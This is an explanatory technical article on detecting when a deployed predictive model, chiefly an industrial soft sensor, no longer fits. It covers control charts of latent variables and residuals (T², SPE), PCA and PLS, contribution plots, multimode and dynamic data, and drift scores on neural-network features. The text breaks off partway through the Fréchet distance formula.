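# Detecting When a Deployed Model No Longer Fits by Monitoring Its Latent Variables and Residuals, and Deciding When to Update It

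## Why a deployed model stops fitting, and what a monitor watches

A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity from known ones. People fit it to records from a past period, and once deployed it keeps producing estimates whether or not conditions still resemble that period. Model monitoring means checking whether a running model still fits. Much of the practical literature comes from chemical plants and refineries, where engineers call such models soft sensors.

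A soft sensor estimates product quality from quantities that instruments measure continuously, such as temperatures, pressures and flows. The estimate is useful because measuring quality directly is slow or expensive. According to Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, plants usually take laboratory samples once per eight-hour shift or once a day.

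Chen, Castillo and colleagues (2015), in *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, followed one such model in a plant with three distillation columns. Instruments recorded 61 variables every hour, and a laboratory analysed the final product about every six hours. The team chose four of these variables as inputs, fitted a linear model to 735 samples from January 2011 to February 2012, and ran it without updates on the next 750 samples, up to May 2013. The unchanged model's estimates were off by 15.8% on average, and for roughly the first 320 of those samples they were clearly offset from the laboratory values. Refitting the model ten times during this period reduced the average error to 12.9%.

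Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of fit to the plant going through several operating conditions (regimes such as a season, a load level or a product grade) that the fitting data did not fully cover. Many other changes can make a model stop fitting. Deposits build up on equipment (fouling), mechanical parts wear, and demand and raw-material prices push a plant towards other products and loads. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), written partly from a refinery, adds changes in the feed and pressure taps that plug up and return wrong readings. *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes* (Kim, 2014) mentions sudden changes such as equipment cleaning and a fresh catalyst, which alters the reaction itself.

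These problems are common in practice. Kim cites a questionnaire in which 15 Japanese companies reported running more than 400 soft sensors in 2009. Siang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in Japan which found that practitioners worried most about maintaining their models, ahead of the models' initial accuracy. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) puts changes in process characteristics and operating conditions first in its list of practical problems identified by a survey.

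### Three signals, one of them late

Suppose two thermometers sit on neighbouring trays of a distillation column. In the reference data, collected while the model demonstrably worked, both read about 80 °C and never differ by more than a few tenths of a degree. Their average therefore describes the pair almost as well as the two separate readings do. This average is a latent variable, one of a few summary quantities computed from many inputs. In practice, latent variables are usually weighted sums with weights determined during fitting, or internal features of a neural network.

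If the thermometers read 80.1 and 80.3, the latent variable is 80.2. Rebuilding each reading from it gives 80.2 twice, which leaves −0.1 and +0.1. This remainder is the input residual, the part of an input that the latent variables fail to reconstruct. Now let the whole column warm until both thermometers read 86. The latent variable moves by about six degrees and the residual is zero. Let one thermometer go wrong instead and read 84 while the other stays at 80. The average moves only to 82, but the residual jumps to ±2, twenty times its former size. A large move in the latent variable means that the plant has gone far along a familiar pattern, and a large residual means that the pattern itself has broken. Monitors therefore plot both: a T² chart for how far the latent variables lie from their reference mean, allowing for their normal variation, and an SPE chart for the squared length of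 the input residual. (SPE stands for "squared prediction error", an unfortunate name, because the chart needs no outcomes at all.)

The same method works on larger problems. In *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Efficient Operation*, Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues (2003) built a soft sensor to estimate the ethane left in the ethylene from a plant at Oita, Japan. They used the values of 17 variables at 20 times, going back 275 minutes, and condensed these 340 inputs into 20 latent variables.

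The remaining signal is the prediction error, the true outcome minus the model's prediction. If the soft sensor puts an impurity at 1.2% and the laboratory finds 1.5%, the prediction error is 0.3 percentage points. It measures accuracy, which is what the user cares about, far more directly than the other two signals, but it arrives last. A computer can calculate the latent variables and the input residual as soon as the inputs arrive, while the prediction error also requires the true outcome. In the plant that Chen and colleagues studied, a fault that began just after a laboratory sample could spoil about six hourly estimates before anyone drew the next sample, and the analysis then takes more time. Researchers on data streams call this delay verification latency, as *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) notes. Outcomes can be even harder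 to obtain outside the process industries, and *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives examples that require manual inspection, costly experiments or intrusive treatments.

Laboratory results can be wrong as well as late, because laboratory devices drift too. Siang and colleagues describe plants where an operator accepts or rejects each result before the control system may use it. They also warn that each result must be compared with the prediction for the time the sample was drawn. Comparing it with the prediction for the time the result came back produces an error that has nothing to do with the model.

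### What can shift, and when it matters

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution, which gives how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

The first factor describes which readings the plant produces. The second describes which outcomes go with given readings. A model is meant to capture the second factor, but can learn it only for the kinds of readings the plant has produced.

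An input shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, when a plant raises its load, flows and temperatures leave their old range, but the chemistry does not change. A concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). As a catalyst ages, for example, the same temperatures, pressures and flows result in more impurity. Some events cause both shifts. If a plant replaces a thermometer with one that reads two degrees high, the distribution of readings moves, and a reading of 82 now corresponds to the quality that used to correspond to 80.

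Papers use the terms for drift inconsistently. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data, "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), also called input shift or covariate shift, and "real drift" for a change in P(Y | X). They note that other authors use "concept drift" only for real drift. They also classify changes by how they unfold over time: an abrupt change happens at once, an incremental one moves smoothly, a gradual one mixes old and new conditions for a while, and a recurring one, such as a season, brings old conditions back.

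Neither factor settles the practical question, which is whether the model has become worse. A harmful shift is a change of either kind that raises the model's error by more than its user can accept. For a model f with mean squared error R₀ on the reference data and Rₜ now, that means

Rₜ − R₀ > δ, where Rₜ = Eₜ[(Y − f(X))²]

Here Eₜ is the average over present conditions. The user has to choose the tolerance δ, since it can't be calculated from the data.

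A toy example shows that the two questions are independent. Suppose the true relation is Y = X², and X is spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the reference data. The best-fitting straight line is f(x) = 2x − 2/3, with a root mean square error of 0.30.

| What changes | Kind of shift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.30 |
| X settles close to 1.6 | Input shift | about 0.03 |
| X settles close to 4 | Input shift | about 8.7 |
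| X as before, but Y = X² + 1 | Concept shift | 1.04 |

One input shift makes the model ten times better, and another ruins it. The concept shift more than triples the error without changing the inputs, so a chart of inputs alone cannot detect it.

Real plants show the same spread. *Staying Alive* (2025), a study of how to maintain neural networks in service, examines a model of a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, under several process changes. Without maintenance, the model's error was one to two orders of magnitude higher after a rise in pressure drop and after a valve leak than in the other scenarios. Harm also depends on the model. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compares several soft sensors on one cracker whose operating conditions seemed to change considerably late in the test. The more elaborate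 sensors, with five to eleven inputs, all drifted away from the measurements. A plain reference sensor with three inputs continued to perform well, although it had the largest average error over random splits of the data. Hinder and colleagues likewise conclude from theory that the connection between a change in the distribution and a model's loss is vague and depends heavily on the type of model.

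A concept shift may also be local. For example, the relation between inputs and outcome can change only at high load, in which case the average error over all recent predictions understates the error at high load.

### The control chart

The tool for watching these signals is the control chart. Walter Shewhart, who worked on the reliability of telephone equipment at Bell Labs, proposed it in a one-page memorandum on 16 May 1924. He wanted to separate the variation that a process always shows from variation with a special cause that somebody ought to find.

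To make a chart, an engineer computes a statistic from reference data, with one value per check, such as the mean of a few measurements. The spread of this statistic over the reference data sets a control limit, above which the chart raises an alarm. Many charts also have a lower limit. Shewhart placed his limits three standard deviations from the mean. If the statistic averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the limits are 44 and 56, and a reading of 57 raises an alarm. If the statistic follows a bell curve, about one check in 370 will fall outside the limits even when nothing has changed. On a chart checked hourly, that is a false alarm about every fifteen days.

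Monitoring a model means applying this recipe to its latent variables, its input residuals and, once outcomes are known, its prediction errors. Kamohara and colleagues applied it to the ethylene soft sensor, with control limits of 200 for T² and 100 for the SPE chart, which they chose to represent 99% confidence. During about a hundred hours of trouble, the operators considerably changed how they ran the column. The soft sensor's errors became large, and both statistics rose far above their limits, as intended. In August 2002, the plant was running close to its optimum under an improved control system. T² was clearly higher than it had been the previous November, but the errors remained small.

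The chart worked as intended in the August episode. Kamohara and colleagues state that "abnormality" means only that present conditions differ from those behind the fitting data. A control limit describes the reference period and gives no information about δ. The charts were useful in the bad episode, but the evidence comes from one plant and three stretches of data, and the people who built the system also evaluated it.

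### Why not simply refit all the time?

Refitting the model whenever a new outcome arrives would remove the need for alarms, but Chen and colleagues recommend against it, even though it was slightly more accurate than their own method in their test. Its average error was 11.6%, against 12.9% for their method with ten refits. Under constant refitting the model's coefficients oscillated strongly and some changed sign, so a variable that raises the quality figure according to years of data would, for a few samples, lower it in the model. An engineer cannot explain such a model to the people who run the column, and it's unclear how it would behave in conditions slightly different from last week's. Bell's engineers had run into a related problem before Shewhart's memorandum, when continual adjustment in reaction to every defect increased the variation they wanted to reduce.

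Bad data also cause problems when a model is updated. Between about the 140th and 160th test samples, the T² and SPE charts showed that the plant itself was in an abnormal state, so Chen and colleagues held back the refit for that stretch. A model that learned from every sample would have learned the fault. Ordinary noise causes problems too. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* warns that simple replay of recent samples often leads a model to fit random fluctuations.

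Refitting also takes time. Each refit by Chen and colleagues used twenty new outcomes, which take five days to collect at one laboratory result every six hours. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) add in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that many plants freeze a model once it has passed validation, and that changing its parameters voids the certification.

Continual updating can still work. Kim describes a soft sensor at the same Oita complex that builds a new local model for every estimate from a database that always holds the 30 newest samples. Its typical error was about 30% lower than its predecessor's, and the control system around it ran stably for more than two years. But the database also permanently keeps 395 older samples to prevent overfitting and cope with abrupt changes, and somebody had to choose them by trial and error.

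### The order of work

Most practitioners refit their models from time to time, rather than never or constantly. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) distinguishes retraining on a schedule, such as daily or weekly, from retraining on a trigger. Its rule of thumb for the trigger is to retrain when a monitoring statistic stays above its threshold for several consecutive windows, or when performance falls by more than a set percentage. How well such a rule works depends on the quality of the statistic and the threshold, so these have to be worked out first.

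The engineer uses reference data to build charts of the latent variables and input residuals, then sets control limits that give a false alarm rate the staff can tolerate. Single checks often miss small or slow changes, so the engineer combines evidence over many checks. Before anyone relies on the charts, the engineer tests them on known cases of real degradation, because some harmful shifts do not appear in the inputs. As outcomes come in, they provide a separate check on the predictions. An alarm from any of these sources starts an investigation into whether the instrument, the plant, the laboratory or the model is at fault, and only a fault in the model is a reason to update it. After an update, the engineer also rebuilds the charts, because their latent variables and limits belong to the old model.

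## Building charts of latent variables and residuals

In the thermometer example, an average served as the latent variable because the two readings move together. With sixty instruments, nobody can pick the weights by eye, so they usually come from principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated measurements with a few uncorrelated weighted sums. *Data-Driven Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis* (Melo, Câmara and Pinto, 2024) traces the spread of PCA through the process industries to the late 1980s, when computers became widely available. PCA is still used today. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) includes PCA monitoring in a system where language-model agents respond to faults in a simulated acetone plant.

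### Preparing the reference data

MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, build the monitoring model from periods when the plant ran well and exclude every event that the charts should detect later. If a month of fouling stays in the reference data, fouling counts as normal variation and the charts will not respond to the next episode. A soft sensor, as a predictive model, needs data spread evenly over every region in which it will run, so the records used to build a good one can make a poor reference set for the charts that monitor it.

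When cleaning data, MacGregor and Kourti discard true measurement errors but investigate when a few odd points occur together, since these may reflect a real event. Archived data can also have damage that no outlier check reveals. Plant databases often compress each variable separately to save space, which usually destroys the relations that an SPE chart checks between variables.

The next step is to scale the inputs, because PCA finds the directions of largest variance, and a flow recorded in thousands of kilograms per hour would dominate a pressure of two bar. Engineers usually subtract each input's reference mean and divide by its reference standard deviation. If some inputs matter more than others, engineers can divide by the width of each input's specification range instead.

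### From readings to two charts

Let x be a scaled reading of m inputs. PCA computes the eigenvectors p₁, p₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix of the scaled reference data. Each eigenvector is a set of input weights whose squares add up to 1. The first gives the weighted sum with the largest variance in the reference data, the second gives the one with the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalue λₐ is the variance of the a-th sum.

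The engineer keeps the first A components. For each new reading a computer then calculates

tₐ = pₐ · x (the latent variables)

x̂ = t₁p₁ + … + t_A p_A (the reading as rebuilt from them)

e = x − x̂ (the input residual)

and plots two numbers:

T² = Σ tₐ²/λₐ, summed over the A retained components

SPE = ‖e‖² = Σ eᵢ², summed over the m inputs

Dividing by λₐ scales each retained component by its normal variance, so a component that normally varies widely has to move further to add the same amount to T². MacGregor and Kourti include only the first A components in T² because the last components usually have tiny variances. If one has a variance of 0.0001, a deviation of 0.05 along it would add 25 to T², although it barely changes any reading. They leave the remaining components to a second chart, of SPE, which adds up squares without dividing by anything.

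Some authors write D for T² and Q for SPE. The JMP statistics package also plots a "distance to model", which is SPE multiplied by a constant (*Statistical Details for Monitoring Statistics*, 2026).

### Two sensors by hand

Two standardised sensors with a correlation of 0.9 have a covariance matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The first eigenvector is (0.707, 0.707), so the first component is essentially the average of the two sensors. It accounts for 95% of the total variance, so one component is enough.

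If both sensors read 3, then t = 0.707 × 3 + 0.707 × 3 = 4.24 and T² = 18/1.9 = 9.47. Rebuilding the readings from t gives 4.24 × 0.707 = 3 for each sensor, so the residual is zero. If one sensor reads 1 and the other −1, then t = 0 and the rebuilt reading is (0, 0). The whole reading is therefore residual, and SPE = 1² + (−1)² = 2.

The 99% control limits are 6.63 for T² and 0.663 for SPE. They come from the formulas used in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008), which assume bell-shaped variation. A later section derives such limits.

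| Reading | T² (limit 6.63) | SPE (limit 0.663) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.05 | 0 | none |
| (3, 3) | 9.47 | 0 | T² |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | SPE |
| (2, 0) | 1.05 | 2 | SPE |

The reading (1, −1) shows why the sensors need to be monitored together. Each sensor is only one standard deviation from its mean, so two separate charts would not flag it. But the difference between the sensors is 2, and in the reference data that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45. MacGregor and Kourti illustrate the same problem with two quality measures that have a correlation of −0.94. One lot of product is within the limits of both measures, and the only sign of a problem is a customer's complaint. When one measure is plotted against the other, that lot is clearly outside the cluster of normal lots.

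MacGregor and Kourti also tried the charts on records from an industrial polymerisation reactor, where quality results arrive several hours after a batch ends. The records cover 25 batches, each with ten variables measured at 83 time points, or 830 inputs per batch. The producer considered two batches bad. MacGregor and Kourti replayed one of these as if it were running live, using a model of the 23 good batches. SPE was above its 95% limit almost throughout, and T² crossed its own limit after about 15 of the 83 time points. That would have left time to correct the batch or at least keep its product separate. However, this was a feasibility study. The researchers knew in advance which batches were bad, and they say reliable limits usually need more than fifty good ones.

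### Letting the outcome choose the latent variables

PCA finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, whether or not those directions relate to the outcome. Partial least squares (PLS) also uses past outcomes. Its first latent variable is the weighted sum of the inputs that has the largest covariance with the outcome. PLS then subtracts from each input the part that this latent variable accounts for and repeats the search on what remains. T² and SPE are defined as before, and computing them for a new reading does not require its outcome. Many soft sensors are already PLS models, so their latent variables and residuals can be charted directly.

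The choice of method can completely change what each chart responds to. Suppose the outcome depends only on the difference between the two sensors above. PLS then finds the weights (0.707, −0.707), and the reading (1, −1) gives T² = 2/0.1 = 20 and SPE = 0. The reading (3, 3) gives T² = 0 and SPE = 18, against an SPE limit that is now 1.9 × 6.63 = 12.6. Both readings still raise an alarm, but each on the opposite chart from before. The T² chart now follows variation that changes the soft sensor's estimate, and a load change that doesn't affect the estimate appears on the SPE chart.

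The drawback is that the PLS residual contains large, ordinary movements as well as noise, so its limit has to be wide. Suppose a third sensor's normal disagreement with the others has a variance of 0.1. A disagreement with a squared length of 2 would stand out on the PCA chart but go unnoticed on the PLS chart, where the limit is more than 12.

T² from PLS can also reflect variation that doesn't matter for the outcome. PLS maximises covariance, which grows with the spread of a weighted sum as well as with its correlation with the outcome. If the outcome depended on sensor 1 alone, the two sensors' covariances with the outcome would be in the ratio 1 to 0.9, so the first latent variable would weight sensor 2 almost as heavily as sensor 1. Canonical correlation analysis, a related method, maximises correlation instead. Melo and colleagues find no consensus on when to use each method.

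MacGregor and Kourti fitted PLS to data from good operation of a simulated polyethylene reactor. Three latent variables explained 90% of the variation in product quality and productivity. They then simulated deposits building up gradually in the reactor's second zone. Both charts raised an alarm soon after the deposits began to form, before the hourly laboratory results could show the problem.

### Tracing an alarm to its inputs

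Neither chart identifies the input behind an alarm. The standard aid is a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the statistic among the inputs. For SPE the division is natural, because SPE is already a sum: input i contributes eᵢ². For T² a common choice is

xᵢ · Σ tₐpₐᵢ/λₐ, summed over the retained components,

where pₐᵢ is the weight of input i in component a. These terms also add up to T². *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) carries both charts and their contributions over to inputs that are whole curves, with integrals over time in place of products of single readings.

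The plot was helpful in the polyethylene simulation. At the first fouled observation, the two largest contributions to SPE came from the temperature of the mixture leaving the second zone and the temperature of the coolant entering that zone's jacket. An operator seeing this would suspect poor heat transfer, and therefore fouling.

A contribution plot can mislead even when only one sensor is faulty. In the earlier reading (2, 0), suppose sensor 1 reads two units high and sensor 2 is correct. The residual is (1, −1), so each sensor contributes 1. This happens because compressing the readings into a latent variable and rebuilding them spreads the fault to the healthy sensor, an effect called smearing.

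With more sensors, the largest bar can even belong to a healthy sensor. Alcala and Qin prove this with three sensors and two retained components, which leave a single residual direction. Suppose that direction is (0.8, 0.52, 0.3) and only sensor 3 is faulty, reading 5 units high. The residual is (1.2, 0.78, 0.45), and the contributions are 1.44, 0.61 and 0.20. Sensor 1's bar is about seven times as tall as the faulty sensor's, and this ratio is the same for a fault of any size.

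Alcala and Qin propose reconstruction-based contributions as a remedy. A sensor's contribution is the largest reduction in SPE that correcting its reading alone can achieve, which equals eᵢ² divided by 1 − Σ pₐᵢ². They prove that when a single sensor is off and the others are at their means, no healthy sensor can score higher than the faulty one, though it can tie. In the three-sensor case all three score 2.25, because correcting any one of them removes the mismatch completely. With a single residual direction, no plot of SPE can show which sensor is wrong.

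They also simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults of random size in a process with six sensors. SPE detected 78.4% of the faults and T² only 25.7%, as expected when a failing sensor breaks the pattern. Among the faults that SPE detected, the tallest bar belonged to the faulty sensor in 78.3% of cases on the ordinary SPE plot and in 90.9% on the reconstruction-based plot.

When two sensors fail together, the results are much worse. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013) simulated such faults in a similar six-sensor process. Ordinary SPE contributions identified the faulty pair in at most 7% of cases. Picking the sensors with the largest standardised readings worked much better, and contribution plots beat it only for small faults in a single sensor. In *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process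 Control*, Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017) compared four methods on simulated and realistic data and also found that examining the inputs one at a time was more reliable.

Their tests somewhat favour looking at individual readings. Both teams created faults by altering the readings of chosen sensors, so those sensors were bound to stand out once the change was large. Faults in the process itself, such as fouling, move several inputs at once, and in a reading like (1, −1) neither value is unusual on its own. A sensible routine is to detect with T² and SPE, look at the standardised readings next, and turn to contributions if every reading looks ordinary. The tall bars in the contribution plot then mark a group of related inputs worth inspecting. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues would use contributions only where the components have a clear physical meaning, which they say is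 rare.

### How many components to keep

The number of components, A, determines which movements count as part of the pattern. According to Melo and colleagues, a common rule is to keep enough components to explain about 90% of the variance. MacGregor and Kourti consider cross-validation perhaps the most reliable method. This means fitting the model on part of the reference data and adding components as long as they improve its reconstruction of the rest.

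Keeping too few components leaves ordinary variation in the residual, which raises the SPE limit, so small breaks in the pattern stay below it. Keeping too many adds noise to T² and raises the T² limit instead. If the two-sensor model keeps both components, SPE is always zero and the 99% limit for T² becomes 9.21. A reading of (2.9, 2.9) has T² = 8.85, so it raises an alarm with one component but not with two.

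The polymerisation data show why choosing the number of components by variance can go wrong. When MacGregor and Kourti fitted PCA to all 25 batches, one of the bad batches stood out on the first component and the other on the fourth. With only three components, the second fault would have moved from the T² chart to the SPE chart, where it would have been mixed with all the other variation in the residual.

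Choosing the wrong number of components also makes diagnosis less accurate. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues generated their data from three underlying variables, so they knew that three components was the right number. For single-sensor faults, SPE contributions identified the faulty sensor less often with two or four components than with three.

In practice nobody knows the right number of components, and there may not be one. Tamura and Tsujita show in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions and Sensitivity* that the sensitivity of PCA charts generally depends on the number of components. Most selection methods recommend a single number, which can be a poor choice for certain faults. If records of past faults exist, running them through charts with different numbers of components is more informative than any percentage of variance explained.

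Some faults are hard to detect whatever the choice of A. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) examines two faults. The charts detected the easy one, but the hard one barely showed, and adding components did not help. The paper attributes this to PCA being linear. A linear model cannot represent a curved normal pattern, so the curvature ends up in the residual and hides the fault.

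### Several operating conditions in one reference set

Plants rarely run under a single operating condition. MacGregor and Kourti describe 350 hours of records from a mineral flotation plant. A plot of the hours on the first latent variables showed three separate clusters, each from a different operating condition. Plots of the individual variables would not have revealed these clusters.

Pooling such clusters into one reference set makes T² much less sensitive to abnormal values. Suppose a latent variable averages about −4 in one condition and +4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the plant spends equal time in both. The pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 17. A value of 0 is four standard deviations from the mean of either condition, yet it gives T² = 0. A value of 8, four standard deviations above the upper mean, gives only T² = 64/17 = 3.8. The chart raises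 no alarm until the variable goes above 10.6 or below −10.6.

Reference data that cover a broad range of operating conditions suit a soft sensor but cause problems for its charts. The simplest fix is to build a separate PCA model for each condition, with its own mean, components and limits. Engineers can sort the reference data by condition using their knowledge of the plant or a clustering algorithm. Melo and colleagues also describe Gaussian mixture models, which represent the data as several overlapping bell-shaped distributions and find the clusters during fitting. Separate models need enough data from every condition and a way to choose the right one for each new reading, and choosing is hardest during a transition between conditions.

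New conditions also appear after the charts are in service. Refitting PCA on the newest data alone would lose the old pattern. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) modifies PCA to learn one condition after another while retaining what it learned from earlier ones.

### Readings that depend on earlier readings

Standard PCA assumes that the reference data are independent readings from a steady process. In a real plant, though, the temperature now is close to what it was a minute ago. Melo and colleagues warn that this dependence makes the normal region too large, so faults go undetected.

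Mu and Venkatasubramanian (2003), in *PCA with Efficient Statistical Testing Method for Process Monitoring*, simulated a small process whose state depends on its past, and fitted PCA with two components to 200 normal readings. Over 1,000 further normal readings, T² exceeded its 99% limit 4 times and SPE 6 times, fewer than the ten expected for each. But when they shifted the mean of one random disturbance by half its standard deviation, neither chart detected the change effectively. Charts of single readings might miss a shift that small even without time dependence, so the experiment does not show whether time dependence caused the failure.

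One remedy is to add earlier readings as extra inputs. If a single sensor's successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, using the present and previous readings as two inputs reproduces the two-sensor example. The pair (1, −1) now means that the reading jumped from −1 to 1 in one step. The SPE chart raises an alarm because that jump is unusual, even though both values are ordinary.

Adding lagged inputs can greatly increase the number of variables. In the ethylene soft sensor, 17 variables became 340 inputs. Melo and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of reducing dimensions and leaves the link between the latent variables and the dynamics unclear. They also cover newer alternatives, including dynamic-inner PCA, which extracts latent variables that behave as time series. The remainder has little or no dependence on time, so ordinary PCA charts can monitor it.

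Slow feature analysis builds latent variables as weighted sums of the inputs that change as little as possible from one reading to the next. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the calculation in *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data*. The method first applies PCA to the inputs and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all have a variance of 1. It then applies PCA to the differences between consecutive readings of these components. The directions with the smallest variance are the slow features. If a feature has a variance of 1 and a correlation ρ between successive readings, its changes between readings have a variance of ω = 2(1 − ρ), which is 0.02 for a very slow feature with ρ = 0.99 and 2 for pure noise.

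The slow features and the fast features each get two charts. One plots the sum of the squared features, which works like T². The other plots the sum of the squared steps, each divided by that feature's ω. If a slow feature with ω = 0.02 jumps by 0.6 in one step, it adds 0.36/0.02 = 18 to the second sum, even though a level of 0.6 is ordinary. Separate charts for level and speed also help distinguish a new operating condition from a fault.

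Slow features can be useful for monitoring a deployed model because gradual processes such as fouling and wear may account for very little of the variance, in which case PCA would leave them in the residual. Slow feature analysis rescales all directions to equal variance, so a direction with small variance can still rank first if the data change slowly along it. The rescaling also magnifies noise in directions where the inputs hardly vary, so an engineer has to remove those directions before looking for slow ones.

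## Monitoring the internal features of a neural network

PCA, PLS and slow feature analysis are linear methods, so they cannot represent a curved normal pattern, but a neural network can. It passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. A layer's outputs for one input are called features, or an embedding, and they can serve as latent variables. Obtaining them takes no extra computation, because a deployed network already computes them for every prediction. However, there are many of them. BERT, a widely used language model, has 768 in its last hidden layer.

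### T² and SPE in feature space

Let h be the feature vector of one input, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the features over the reference data. The squared Mahalanobis distance of h is

d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is T² with every component retained. For the two correlated sensors, it gives 9.47 for the reading (3, 3) and 20 for (1, −1), both above the 99% limit of 9.21.

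A classifier's features usually form one cluster per class, which causes the same problem as pooling operating conditions. The problem can be solved the same way, by computing a separate mean for each class and scoring an input by its distance to the nearest mean.

In *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2021) build this structure in during training by adding a loss term that pulls features towards the centre of their class and pushes the centres apart. Euclidean distance to the nearest centre is then enough, without estimating a covariance matrix. However, a network already in service would need retraining.

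To monitor the residual, an engineer can run PCA on the features, keep the main components and chart the squared length of what remains. The alternative is an autoencoder, a network whose encoder φ compresses an input into a few latent variables and whose decoder ψ rebuilds the input from them. Training minimises the average of ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² over the reference data, and the engineer charts the reconstruction error of each new input in place of SPE. An autoencoder with only linear layers finds the same subspace as PCA, while one with nonlinear layers can fit a curved surface.

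An unfamiliar input can still have a small reconstruction error, because training lowers the error on the reference data but does nothing to keep it high elsewhere. An autoencoder with too many latent variables can learn to copy almost anything. Even one with few latent variables may extend the learned pattern far beyond the reference data, just as the two thermometers left no residual when both read 86.

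A chart of reconstruction error with only an upper limit can also miss very simple inputs. Suppose a vibration signal has a mean of 0 and random noise with a variance of 0.04 that no autoencoder can predict, so the squared error is normally about 0.04 per reading. If the sensor fails and returns a constant 0, the autoencoder reconstructs the signal almost perfectly, the error falls to nearly zero, and the chart raises no alarm. A lower limit on SPE would catch the failed sensor. A T² chart of the autoencoder's latent variables would catch inputs that follow the learned pattern but lie far outside its normal range.

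### Scoring one input or comparing a window

These scores apply to one input at a time, which works when a change makes individual inputs extreme. Detecting a small shift in all inputs requires comparing a window of recent inputs with the reference data. In the simulation by Mu and Venkatasubramanian, charts of single readings missed a shift of half a standard deviation. The mean of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation one-tenth that of a single reading, so the same shift moves the mean by five of its own standard deviations.

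A test on a window of inputs is less likely to detect a change that affects only a few of them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated many kinds of shift in image data and tested whether a window of new images differed from the reference images. With 100 images and their best method, they detected 64% of shifts when every image in the window was altered, but only 25% when a tenth were. They suggest scoring inputs one by one when only a small share are altered.

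Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, combine the two approaches in a system that detects intrusions into computer networks. Its encoder turns each traffic flow into latent variables, from which a single further layer decides whether the flow is benign or an attack. To monitor the system, they freeze the encoder and run k-means, an algorithm that divides points into groups around centres, on the latent variables of historical traffic. They then measure the squared distance D of each flow from its nearest centre and count the flow as an outlier if

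D > mean(D) + α · sd(D)

where the mean and standard deviation come from historical traffic. For each cluster, they divide the share of outliers in recent traffic by the share in historical traffic. A ratio well above 1 indicates a shift. They recommend between one and three clusters per class.

They tested this on several months of traffic from a large company in early 2026. In the cluster that had changed most, 18.7% of recent flows were outliers (1,926 of 10,326), against 0.9% of historical ones (39 of 4,265), a ratio of 20.4. The change is large, but they set α at 3.5 because the ratio peaked there, so 20.4 is the highest ratio they could have reported. A ratio can also depend on very few outliers. One cluster in a public dataset has a ratio of 297, but only one of its 2,696 historical flows was an outlier.

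The method was much worse at identifying which individual flows had changed. In a test where only a small part of the traffic had changed, recall was 84% and precision 50%, each averaged over changed and unchanged flows. Because changed flows were rare, an average precision of 50% means that nearly all the flows the method left unflagged were unchanged, but so were nearly all the flows it flagged. The ratio is useful for detecting that a cluster has changed, but individual outliers can't be assumed to be changed flows.

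### Two distances between windows

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of feature vectors through a kernel, a measure of similarity between two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With m reference points r and n window points w,

MMD² = mean k(r, r′) + mean k(w, w′) − 2 · mean k(r, w)

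If both sets come from the same distribution, points are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is large, one can run a permutation test, which pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a value as large as the original value.

The bandwidth σ determines how close two points must be to count as similar. If it is far too small, no two points are similar, and if it is far too large, all of them are. Rabanser and colleagues base it on the median distance between points. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* uses σ = √(C/2) for C features in its soft sensor for iron-ore sintering. If the features are standardised, two typical points have a similarity of about e⁻² = 0.14, which leaves room for both higher and lower values.

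The Fréchet distance instead fits a multivariate normal distribution to each set and compares the two fits:

F = ‖μᵣ − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_w − 2(ΣᵣΣ_w)^½)

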